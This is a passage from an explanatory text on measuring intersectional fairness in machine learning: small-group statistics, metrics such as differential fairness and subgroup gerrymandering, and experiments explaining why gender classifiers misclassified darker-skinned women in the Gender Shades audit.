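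Switching to Bayesian intervals matters most for tiny groups. One group in a census dataset has only two members. The standard formula puts its rate of favorable decisions between 19.2 and 20.4 percentage points below everyone else's, which is absurdly precise for two people, and the ordinary bootstrap gives the same interval. The Bayesian interval runs from 19 points below to 49 points above, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption. With an assumption based on the training data, it runs from 24 points below to 1 point above.

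Ferrara and colleagues also work out how badly a system must treat a small group before their test can detect it. If 30% of all people get a negative decision, at least six members of a group of ten must get one. If 50% do, at least nine must. If 90% do, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them get negative decisions. Tommie Moore had the same problem when the judges would not infer discrimination from a shortfall of two supervisors. If Black women's fair share was four of the 91 posts, as the judges estimated, chance alone would leave them with two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. The judges were right that the shortfall proved little, but it didn't show that the company was fair either.

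Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. The size-adaptive test, by contrast, will flag even a trivial gap in a large group as a violation. It also checks each group separately at the 5% level, so an auditor who runs it on 100 fairly treated groups should expect about five false alarms.

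### Two clinical models with shuffled groups

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, tested their auditing toolkit, FairLogue, on two medical prediction tasks with data from All of Us, a large American health research program. They found larger disparities between groups defined by a combination of attributes than between groups defined by a single attribute. To estimate how large the disparities would be if group membership were random, they kept each patient's prediction and outcome but shuffled the group labels. Most of the observed disparities were comparable to those found after shuffling.

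One task was to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 people with an irregular heartbeat. The model's developers had already adjusted it to reduce differences between groups. These are the gaps that remained, in percentage points:

| Gap between groups | Race | Gender | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a stroke | 13.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| False positive rate | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
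| Share of actual strokes predicted | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

Combining the attributes hardly changes the top two rows, but it triples the largest gap in the bottom row, which has the least data because it counts only the 977 people who had a stroke. If strokes were equally common in every group, about 130 of these people were Black, or roughly 65 of each sex, and the standard error for each of those two groups is around 6 points. A gap of 9.4 points between the best and worst of four groups could therefore easily be due to chance.

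The racial gap in false positives is harder to attribute to chance. A gap of 10.1 points would be roughly five standard errors even in the smaller test set, which had 679 Black participants. The shuffled comparison doesn't settle whether the gap is due to chance, because it uses error rates adjusted for patients' other characteristics and allows 10 points of unfairness.

The other task was to predict bleeding among 12,850 people taking common antidepressants, 667 of whom bled. Again the gaps were small for false positives and large for the share of actual cases predicted. Only 43 of the people taking citalopram, one of the drugs, were Asian. At the average rate, about two of them would have bled, so the share of actual cases predicted in this group could only be about 0%, 50% or 100%. Some disparities in this task exceeded the 10-point tolerance after the shuffled comparison, but Souligne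 and Subbian discount them because the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Overlap is a poor test, because two rates 10 points apart, each with a standard error of 3 points, have overlapping intervals even though the difference between them is statistically significant.

Souligne and Subbian suggest that the disparities come from factors associated with race and gender, such as other illnesses, medication or income. That may be true of the racial gap in false positives, but chance alone is enough to explain a success rate calculated from two patients.

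## Fairness measures that cover many combined groups

An auditor who tests 32 groups gets 32 error rates, each with its own margin of error. Publishing the full list is the most informative option, but the list can't serve as a pass mark, and it doesn't show which of two versions of a program is fairer. Training a model to be fair also requires a single number for the training algorithm to reduce. Researchers have proposed several, which differ mostly in how much weight they give to small groups.

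In an invented example, a program decides on 1,000 loan applications from people who would all repay. It should approve everyone, so a group's approval rate is also the program's accuracy for that group.

| Invented group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| White women | 300 | 165 | 55% |
| Black men | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% |
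| **All** | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

### The largest gap and the lowest ratio

The simplest measures compare only the best-served and worst-served groups. In the loan example, the largest gap is 50 percentage points, between white men and Black women. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) instead divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 20/70, or 0.29. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The method works for any rate, including the false positive rate, and it extends the four-fifths rule to every pair of combined groups.

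Ghosh and colleagues link the idea to John Rawls, the philosopher who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. The link is loose because the lender could reach a perfect ratio without helping any group, by approving only 20% of the applicants in each.

One test of the measure uses a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. A false negative is a student who passes although the model predicted failure. The false negative rate is 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so women seem better served, but it is 3.9% for Black women and 1.5% for white men. The extremes are Asian women at 0.24% and Black men at 6.5%, a ratio of about 0.04. This ratio is fragile because a single mistake among 417 people would produce the reported rate for Asian women, and a second mistake would double the ratio. If the ratio is calculated from the shares of correct predictions, it is 0.94,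 which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule.

### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, also compare groups by ratios, but they check every possible outcome. A program is ε-differentially fair if, for each outcome and each pair of groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group i) / P(outcome | group j) ≤ e^ε

Here e is the constant 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is zero when all groups have the same chance of every outcome. In the loan example, white men are 3.5 times as likely as Black women to get a loan, and Black women are 2.7 times as likely as white men to be turned down. The value of ε is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, so here it is 1.25. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

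Checking every outcome can change the result a great deal. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, an employer hires everyone who passes a test, and 31% of one group and 93% of another pass. The second group is three times as likely to be hired, but the first is ten times as likely to be rejected, so ε is 2.34.

The formula comes from privacy research, and it offers some privacy here too. When ε is small, someone who sees only the decision learns little about the applicant's race or sex.

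Foulds and colleagues proved that a limit on ε for the combined groups also holds for each attribute alone, since a broad group's rate is an average of the rates within it. An auditor therefore only has to check the finest groups. In the loan example, ε is 0.37 for gender and 0.48 for race, both well below 1.25.

Those are also the groups with the least data. If the lender had approved no Black women, ε would be infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each count. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) states that when there are many attributes, most groups are nearly empty and the constant largely determines the result.

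### Fairness gerrymandering and weighting by size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the pattern in the invented hiring table "fairness gerrymandering". The name refers to drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result, though they note that the pattern can also arise by accident. In their more extreme example, a population is split evenly by race and sex, and a program approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of all men, women, Black people and white people, but no Black women or white men.

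To rule this out, Kearns and colleagues require the following of every group in a chosen family of groups:

(group's share of the population) × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

The limit γ (gamma) is a number that the auditor picks. The rate can be the approval rate or, in another version, the false positive rate, in which case the share counts only people who should get a negative decision. The family normally includes broad groups as well as combined ones, because a limit on the small groups doesn't automatically protect the large ones. For the loan example, the scores are:

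| Group | Share | Distance from the 60% average (points) | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | +10 | 0.050 |
| White women | 30% | −5 | 0.015 |
| Black men | 15% | −10 | 0.015 |
| Black women | 5% | −40 | 0.020 |
| All women | 35% | −10 | 0.035 |
| All Black applicants | 20% | −17.5 | 0.035 |

Multiplying each score by the 1,000 applicants converts it to a number of loans. Black women got 20 fewer loans than they would have at the average rate, and white men got 50 more. White men therefore have the highest score, although the lender treated them best. A group always has the same score as the rest of the population, so the 0.050 also means that everyone else combined got 50 fewer loans than they would have at the average rate.

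Fairness measures must limit which groups they cover. Any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the "group" of people it got wrong, and equality for that group would require a program that makes no mistakes. Kearns and colleagues use groups that a simple rule on protected attributes can describe, such as a combination of race, sex and age.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

Even simple rules can describe millions of groups, too many to check one at a time. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem:

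1. Record the program's decision for each person.
2. Train a second model to predict those decisions from protected attributes alone, without income or other legitimate information.
3. Treat the people for whom this model predicts approval, or those for whom it predicts refusal, as a group, and calculate the group's score.

If race, sex and age predict the decisions better than guessing, some group defined by them must be getting different treatment. In the gerrymandered example, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions, but the rule "refuse Black women and approve everyone else" matches 75% of them, an advantage of 0.25 over a coin toss. Kearns and colleagues proved that when a program approves half of all people, a rule with that advantage always yields a group with a score of at least half as much, 0.125. Black women have exactly this score because they are a quarter of the population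 and their approval rate is 50 points below average (0.25 × 0.5).

The proof also works in reverse, so finding unfair groups is about as hard as the prediction problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can solve it in every case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, note that nearly all work on correcting unfairness to subgroups assumes a solver for this problem, although nobody knows an efficient one. Efficient methods exist for the underlying prediction problem when the data follow a bell curve, but data on race and sex do not follow one.

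Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression as a shortcut. It is fast but can miss the worst group, in which case the auditor will pass an unfair program. To measure how much it misses, Němeček and colleagues used mixed-integer optimization, which keeps searching until it can prove that no worse group exists. They ran both methods on samples of 50,000 people from five sets of Californian census records. For groups defined by plain combinations of attributes, the exact search found the worst group and proved that it was the worst. It ran out of time on the broader kind of group that Kearns and colleagues use, which gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total passes a cutoff. Even so, it consistently found groups with notably higher unfairness scores than the shortcut did, so a pass from the older software is weak evidence of fairness.

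Němeček and colleagues also proved that the size-weighted score ranks groups in the same order as a measure that is easier to explain, the group's share of the people refused minus its share of those approved. Black women are 10% of the people the invented lender refused and 1.7% of those it approved. The difference of 8.3 percentage points equals their score of 0.020 divided by the approval rate (0.6) times the refusal rate (0.4).

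### Whether a small group should count for less

Weighting by size helps statistically because small groups have noisy rates. Black women's 20% approval rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with two points for white men's 70%. Multiplying each error by the group's share of the data gives about 0.003 for Black women and 0.010 for white men, so the smaller group now has the smaller error. A moderately large dataset can therefore give reliable weighted scores for a huge number of groups at once, which is impossible for the unweighted rates.

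Foulds and colleagues reject weighting unfairness by group size, but they concede that a utilitarian could defend it, since reducing unfairness to a large group may do more total good. Group size is a reasonable basis for deciding which problem to fix first, but it doesn't measure how badly any one person in the group fares.

Himmelreich and colleagues, in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, set out three requirements for a measure of intersectional fairness. One, which they call minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for some groups, particularly those with a history of discrimination. Weighting groups by size violates this requirement whenever such groups are small. With a limit of 0.01, a program could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, and right about everyone else, and that group's score would still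 be within the limit. With a limit of 0.03, the invented lender could refuse all 50 Black women and their score would still be within the limit, at 0.0295. The lender would fail only because other groups, such as white men at 0.055, exceed the limit.

Another requirement is consistent conceptualization, which means that the formula should match the idea of fairness behind it, without hidden exceptions. Differential fairness meets this standard because it requires near-equality between every pair of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize a rule by Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau that is presented as measuring equality but allows severe discrimination as long as few people are likely to face it.

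The remaining requirement, incentive compatibility, rules out measures that reward bad behavior, such as knowingly making wrong predictions. Requiring equal approval rates can encourage this if the groups really do differ in how many people would repay. Himmelreich and colleagues again criticize size weighting, this time because it rewards avoiding data collection. Suppose a program is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, a deviation of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted score is 0.007. If the auditor collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014), and a program that passed now fails although it hasn't changed.

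The numbers can't be quite right, because a program with 15% accuracy on a fifth of the people could not reach 85% overall even if it were perfect for everyone else. If its accuracy on the others stays the same, overall accuracy drops to about 72% and the score is 0.11, still 16 times the original.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested the effect on real datasets by training models on increasingly large samples of a small group. The group's score rose in nearly every case. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the scores stayed level or fell. The bad incentive therefore comes from oversampling, and an auditor can largely remove it by taking the group's share from a census instead of from the test data, although this would not answer the objection from minimal justice.

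### The optimist's and the pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether every group gets good enough results, instead of whether all groups get equal results. The auditor picks a minimum accuracy, c, and calculates each group's measured accuracy plus or minus 1.64 standard errors. The two tests differ in who bears the burden of proof:

- The optimist presumes that the program is fair and fails it only if some group's upper bound is below c.
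- The pessimist presumes that it is unfair and passes it only if every group's lower bound is above c.

If no minimum is fixed, a program can be scored by the lowest upper bound or the lowest lower bound of any group. In the loan example, Black women have the lowest of both, with an upper bound of 29% and a lower bound of 11%. The optimist can't rule out that the program is right at least 29% of the time for every group, while the pessimist is confident only that it is right at least 11% of the time.

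Both tests apply the same standard to every group, whatever its share of the population, and neither rewards making the program worse for anyone. But the optimist's test can discourage data collection, because having less data on a group can make the program look better. If the lender had data on only five Black women and had approved one, the upper bound would be 49% instead of 29%.

To see whether this happens in practice, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on 18 standard datasets, using between 10% and 100% of the data from the group that set the score. Both scores mostly rose as the group's data grew, because the models became more accurate for that group. This is encouraging for the optimist's test, but the researchers had to score the models partly on the same people used to train them, which inflates accuracy. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more training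 data from the effect of more test data. An outside auditor who collects more test cases does not improve the model, so the incentive not to examine the group remains.

The tests can also pick out very different groups. On a well-known census dataset, the optimist's score came from 4,256 white men in their fifties, and the model was correct for about 80% of them. The pessimist's score came from ten men in their sixties whose race the data lists as "other". The model was correct for roughly 87% of them, but the lower bound is 69% because the group is so small. A low score on the pessimist's test may therefore mean that a group needs more data rather than a better model. Himmelreich and colleagues present both tests as illustrations, and in this simple form neither adjusts for the number of groups tested.

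### Which groups to include, and what one number hides

All these measures depend on a list of groups. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, distinguish the groups used to train a model from those used to evaluate it. They recommend evaluating on the finest groups available, with error bars, and also reporting results for larger groups. They found no general rule for choosing training groups.

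In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used Californian census records of people whom American statistics often combine as "Asian Pacific Islander". They trained a baseline model and five fairness methods with the category whole, split in two, or split into more than ten groups such as Hmong and Cambodian, and always evaluated the models on the finest split. Training with the finest labels did not always give the smallest gaps. In predicting long commutes, the smallest gap, three percentage points, came from the method of Kearns and colleagues trained with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined.

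The category "other" raises a similar problem. In the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose it as their race also identified as Hispanic, so the group was not random. When Wang and colleagues predicted employment, treating "other" as a separate group often worked best. When they predicted income, some methods did better after they moved each person in "other" to the racial group of the person with the most similar record. They advise extreme caution with such reassignment because an algorithm could, for example, assign a non-binary person to a gender that person rejects.

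They also tested whether a model can learn about Black women from other people's data. For predicting income, models trained on only white women, only Black men or only white men ranked Black women about as accurately as one trained on Black women. For predicting commuting, training on Black women worked best, and even the best mixture of Black men and white women did not fully match it, though the results were noisy. Data from related groups can therefore replace a group's own data for some predictions but not others, and testing is needed to find out which.

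Wang and colleagues also object that measures based on the largest gap ignore every group between the highest and the lowest. Success rates of 10%, 20% and 80% give the same gap as 10%, 60% and 80%, although the middle group is far worse off in the first case. The gap also stays the same if two groups swap places. Exchanging the labels "white men" and "Black women" in the loan table would not change it, so the measure takes no account of the history that intersectionality is about.

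Wang and colleagues suggest reporting the order of the groups as well as the gaps between them. On the income data, they compared how often a model recognized high earners in each of four groups defined by race and sex. One fairness method cut the largest gap from 13.9 to 2.8 points. However, the group with the fewest high earners still ranked third of four on average, and the group with the most ranked near the top. A difference of 2.8 points may matter little in one program, but they argue that it adds up if the same group comes out behind in every program it encounters. Because rankings can look just as unequal when the differences are trivial, they are best read alongside the gaps, and reporting both takes little extra work.

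Wang and colleagues recommend choosing which pairs of groups to compare based on the context, rather than comparing the two with the highest and lowest rates. They also warn that always comparing with white men can reinforce the idea that white men are the norm.

### Training models to meet these measures

Kearns and colleagues train a fair model through a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Auditor finds the group with the highest unfairness score and adds a penalty for it, and the Learner looks for the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The final program picks at random from the models produced in all the rounds, so the same applicant could get different decisions on different days.

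They tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and using 18 mostly racial statistics as protected attributes. Always guessing "low crime" is wrong 30% of the time. The trained models ranged from a 12% error rate with an unfairness score of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with a score of zero. The experiment shows that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is manageable on one dataset, but each record describes a whole community rather than a person, and the researchers measured the results on the training records.

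Foulds and colleagues trained models to reduce ε. On census data, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%, while ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43, which cut the largest ratio between groups from about 5 to 1.5. These figures use the model's predicted probabilities. When the researchers counted final yes-or-no decisions, which are what applicants receive, the largest ratio fell only from about 8 to 5.

Němeček and colleagues replaced the game with exact optimization. Their software finds the most accurate model it can, then searches for the worst-treated group. If that group exceeds the limit, the software adds a constraint for it and repeats the process. One dataset had 56 million possible groups, but no training run on any dataset needed more than 47 constraints. The models usually lost little accuracy and stayed within the limit on the training data. On new data, the worst scores were mostly less than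 1.5 times the limit.

Such a small number of constraints is enough partly because the measure weights groups by size. The limit on that dataset was 0.01, which a group with less than 1% of the people cannot exceed. The 12 protected attributes can be combined in 4,096 ways, and each combination divides the population into groups, at most 100 of which can hold 1% or more of the people. So at most about 410,000 of the 56 million groups could exceed the limit. The method does not directly protect the other 99% of groups, which include nearly all of those defined by the most attributes.

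*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that training methods sacrifice accuracy to reduce gaps that are only noise. Its measure, the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the loan example, using 95% intervals and comparing each group with everyone else, Black women's gap of 42 points counts as about 31, Black men's gap of 12 as about 3, and white women's gap of 7 as less than 1. The paper's training method, SAFER, puts most of its penalty on gaps that exceed a similar noise threshold. It also stops the training algorithm from lowering the penalty by making a group's results look noisier.

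In tests with many sparse groups, SAFER balanced accuracy and fairness better than the methods it was compared with, and it barely changed accuracy when no gap was statistically clear. This makes it an improvement over methods that try to correct every observed difference. But like the optimist's test, it can give a score of zero to a small group that the program treats badly, because there is too little data. The overall score is also an average across groups, so one group with an excess of 30 points among 100 groups with none would raise it by only 0.3.

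## Why darker-skinned women were misclassified more often

Error rates alone can't show why the programs in Gender Shades misclassified darker-skinned women so often, because these women differed from the lighter-skinned women in PPB in many ways besides skin color. Possible causes include skin color, lighting and cameras, hair, make-up, facial structure and which faces the programs were trained on.

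Buolamwini and Gebru raised all of these possible causes except hair and make-up, which they covered only under the broad phrase "gender display norms". Their check on the South African portraits suggests that differences between countries' photographs, including lighting, were unlikely to be the main cause. The Swedish portraits all have a shadow on the face, yet the programs did well on Nordic faces. But neither observation rules out an effect of the camera, which can record less detail on a dark face than on a light one in the same room.

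### Changing skin tone in the photographs

Researchers at IBM, one of the audited companies, tried to separate the possible causes in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018). They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments and ran them through the gender classifier that IBM was selling in August 2018. This version was better than the one in the audit, but it still labelled only 82.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, compared with 98.5% of lighter-skinned women.

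Software can store a picture's brightness separately from its color. In these portraits, skin differed from person to person almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers could change a person's skin tone by changing brightness alone. They did this in two ways. A luminance shift finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and moves it up or down. It takes milliseconds, but the results often look unnatural. Optimal transport gives the skin the full spread of brightness values from a target picture of another person, while altering the original as little as possible. The results look more realistic, but each picture takes up to a minute, so the researchers used only ten target pictures.

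IBM's program gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). The scores barely moved:

| | Luminance shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| **212 darker-skinned women, lightened** | | |
| Score changed by 0.1 or less | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Average change (95% interval) | −0.013 to +0.015 | −0.071 to −0.003 |
| Correct only after lightening | 5 women | 9 women |
| **296 lighter-skinned women, darkened** | | |
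| Score changed by 0.1 or less | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Average change (95% interval) | −0.010 to +0.001 | −0.035 to +0.016 |
| Wrong only after darkening | 0 women | 2 women |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is right for most of the women but a little too strong given the results of the more realistic method. With that method, the interval for darker-skinned women excludes zero, and lightening corrected nine of the program's roughly 37 errors on them, or about a quarter. That count leaves out any women whom the program misclassified only after lightening. Brightening a picture also can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the experiment tests the effect of skin tone much better than the effect of exposure.

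### Hair and facial features

Most of the darker-skinned women whom IBM's program mislabelled had short hair. After noticing this, Muthukumar and colleagues sorted all the women by hair length and compared the program's accuracy:

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

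Short hair clearly goes with errors, and more of the darker-skinned women had it. But the same figures imply that hair length accounts for less than a third of the gap. If darker-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as lighter-skinned women did, their accuracy would have risen from about 80% to 84%, still well below the 95% for lighter-skinned women. (These averages are slightly lower than the accuracy that the paper reports elsewhere for the same women, so the split is approximate.)

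The researchers then cropped the pictures so that no hair was visible. They couldn't restrict IBM's product to such crops, so they trained simpler classifiers on numerical descriptions of each face from two existing networks. With descriptions from IBM's network, the classifier correctly identified the gender of 80.6% of lighter-skinned women and 66.3% of darker-skinned women. With descriptions from a newer network, the figures were 97.6% and 82.5% at one setting, and 95.5% and 75.4% at another. The gap remained, so it doesn't depend on hair. Hair may still have contributed to the commercial program's errors, because it was visible in the pictures that program analyzed.

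The last experiment looked for the smallest part of a face that alone is enough to produce the program's answer. Muthukumar and colleagues could not see inside IBM's product, so they ran this search on a network they had trained on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. For women, the search mostly picked out the eyes, cheeks and pink or red lips. For men, it picked out the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network learned to treat make-up as a sign of a woman because celebrities wear so much of it. They add that cheekbones and lips differ on average between women of European and African descent, so a program trained mainly on the first group may misjudge the second.

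That explanation is plausible, but it is the least tested part of the paper. The pictures show what was enough for a correct label, but the errors may have had a different cause. Nobody altered a woman's lips or make-up to see whether her label changed.

The disparity is just as large whatever its cause, and a woman misclassified as male because of her short hair is no better off than one misclassified because of her skin. But the cause affects how to fix the problem. Muthukumar and colleagues had hoped to build a classifier that ignores skin type, which would have reduced the need for varied training pictures. They found that good classifiers nearly ignore it already, so they called for training data that varies by ethnicity, profession, cultural norms and economic status.

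### Generated faces that differ in one respect

Editing photographs works for skin tone but is much harder for hair. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, at Amazon, Caltech and MIT, therefore used generated faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*:

1. An image generator produced 5,000 random faces, and paid annotators rated them for gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes.
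2. From these ratings, the researchers worked out how to adjust the generator's input to change one attribute while mostly leaving the others alone.
3. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set shows one basic face with light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female features, in every combination.
4. Annotators rated the new faces too, and the gender they perceived counted as the correct label. The generator sometimes aimed for a woman when people saw a man.

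The researchers discarded generated faces that were unclear, unrealistic or of children and teenagers, which left 5,335. They tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. On PPB portraits, both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect. In a regression, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all affected the error rate, but skin tone had little effect.

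Balakrishnan and colleagues infer that hair length probably explains the apparent skin color effect in PPB. They report that almost no light-skinned women in PPB have short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 46% in nearly the same portraits, so the two teams must have defined "short" very differently. The cropped pictures are also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on hair alone.

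The experiment did not test facial structure. Each set keeps the basic face the same, and the generator tended to produce white-looking faces because of the Flickr collection it was trained on. Darkening the skin of such a face doesn't give it the facial structure of a typical Rwandan legislator. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, and nobody had rated the images for earrings. The classifiers may have used the earrings as a clue to gender, which would hide errors on dark-skinned women.

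### Whether race or gender can change alone

These experiments test whether the program would have made the same mistake if the woman's skin tone had been different. Crenshaw criticized courts for relying on this kind of "but for" test because it suits people with a single disadvantage. The generated sets avoid part of her criticism because they vary skin, hair and gender in combination. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the joint effect of skin tone and hair length on errors differed from the sum of their separate effects.

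An audit like Gender Shades measures how often a program fails on real people, with the hair and faces they actually have. It can't isolate a cause, but it also doesn't depend on generated faces. Experimental results can be expected to hold for a population only if the generated faces cover the people in it. Balakrishnan and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in arguing that the results hold for any population because they describe the program itself.

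An experimenter can reasonably change skin tone by itself, but not race, because no single visible attribute amounts to race. An experimenter who changes skin, hair and facial structure together can't tell which one mattered.

Gender is also hard to separate from other parts of a person's appearance. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often gave him a beard, probably because long hair and beards went together in its training pictures. The researchers treat the beard as an error to correct, but they are less sure about earrings, which may be part of how a culture defines gender. A test that changes "gender" while holding hair, make-up and jewelry constant measures something narrower than what most people mean by the word. The researchers warn that a regression like theirs shouldn't adjust for anything influenced by the attribute being studied, yet theirs includes make-up and beards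 alongside gender, which plainly influences both.

Experiments of this kind are therefore useful for finding which cues a program uses, but they are weak evidence that race or gender makes no difference. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach to face recognition, with human annotators checking the generated faces.

### Generated women with "negative" attributes

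Newer evidence suggests that programs still rely on a narrow standard of what a woman looks like. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate 26,400 faces. Their prompts asked for women and men of three races, with contrasting traits such as happy or unhappy, intelligent or unintelligent, and attractive or unattractive. They then cropped the images to the face and ran three free gender classifiers on them.

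The adjective greatly affected accuracy for women. On faces from the older generator, the program InsightFace correctly labelled 84.8% of "happy" women and 28.5% of "unhappy" ones, while DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% and 11.3%. On faces from the newer generator, InsightFace correctly labelled only 12.3% of "unhappy" women, and DeepFace only 9.7%. Among the "unhappy" Black women in that set, InsightFace correctly labelled 1%. DeepFace was right about at least 98.5% of men, whatever the adjective.

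Accuracy was so far below 50% that the programs were consistently classifying these faces as male, not guessing. In the newer pictures, "unhappy" women look older and less groomed and wear no make-up, which fits the earlier finding that make-up serves as a cue. But age, expression and make-up changed together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Doh and colleagues interpret the result as a penalty on women who don't meet conventional standards of beauty.

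The generated faces' correct labels come from the wording of the request, and no human checked whether the faces looked like women. This would be a serious problem if all three classifiers had failed, but the third, released with the FairFace collection, labelled at least 88.7% of the women correctly for every adjective and both generators. Most of the faces must therefore contain enough information to identify them as women.

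Hair remains a cue in more general systems. *FHIBE*, a post about Sony's dataset of the same name, reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, misgendered people in the dataset based on their hairstyle and presentation. In Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Alice Xiang, who led the project's paper, says that such models often associate long hair with "she" and short hair with "he".

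### Training data

Training data and cues such as hair or make-up are compatible explanations. The training data may explain why a program uses a particular cue, and the cue determines which women it misclassifies. A program that relies on lipstick, for example, does so because lipstick predicted the right answer in the pictures it learned from.

Another proposed explanation is that the faces themselves are harder to classify. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) tested several types of network and, according to *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (2025), attributes Black women's high error rate to their facial similarity to Black men. But similarity depends on what a program has learned to look for. On faces that the older Stable Diffusion generated from prompts without adjectives,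 DeepFace recognized 32.5% of Black women and 56% of white women, while the FairFace classifier recognized about 95% of both. FairFace's racially balanced training pictures are the obvious explanation, though the two programs may differ in other ways.

The cleanest test of training data concerns East Asian women. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, started with a classifier that correctly classified 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women in a mostly East Asian test collection. They used it to label new pictures, kept equal numbers of the faces it classified as male and female with high confidence, and retrained it on those. Its accuracy on women rose to 52.1% when the new pictures were about 12,000 Black faces and to 65.6% when they were about 12,000 East Asian faces, while accuracy on men was nearly the same in both cases. Only the race of the people in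 the new pictures differed, so this is good evidence that a classifier does better on women who resemble those in its training data. However, this is a single comparison, and it has not been run on darker-skinned women.

Evidence on Black women is weaker. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same network on three collections, ending with their own BalancedFace, which evens out combinations of age, race and gender:

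| Share labelled correctly | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

The gap between white and Black women shrinks from 28 points to about six, which Bahiru and colleagues treat as a success for balanced data. But as accuracy rose for Black women, it fell for Black men, and the average of the two groups was 73.8% with UTKFace and 72.8% with BalancedFace. The network trained on BalancedFace labeled fewer of these faces male but was no better at telling Black women from Black men, and changing the classification threshold might have had the same effect. The researchers also seem to have tested each network on held-out pictures from its own collection, in which case some of the difference may come from easier or harder test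 pictures.

Balancing the training data by race isn't enough to close the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained a classifier on FairFace with equal numbers of women and men, and it still did worst on darker-skinned women in PPB. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues trained a face recognition system from scratch on equal numbers of women and men, and it was still less accurate for women.

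One likely reason is that equal numbers don't guarantee variety within a group. A collection could contain as many Black women as white men and still have few Black women with short hair and no make-up. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, rather than just adding more darker-skinned women.

Unrepresentative training data is the best-supported explanation for the gap in Gender Shades, but nobody has confirmed it for the three audited products. Their makers didn't disclose the training data they used in 2017. Later updates don't settle the question because outsiders can't separate the effect of new training images from the effects of other changes.

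## How the companies responded and what the 2018 re-audit found

Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the company behind Face++, each released a new gender classifier within about six months of receiving the Gender Shades results. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, tested the new versions on the same portraits. Microsoft and Megvii had nearly closed the error gap, and IBM had halved it.

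### Private notice before publication

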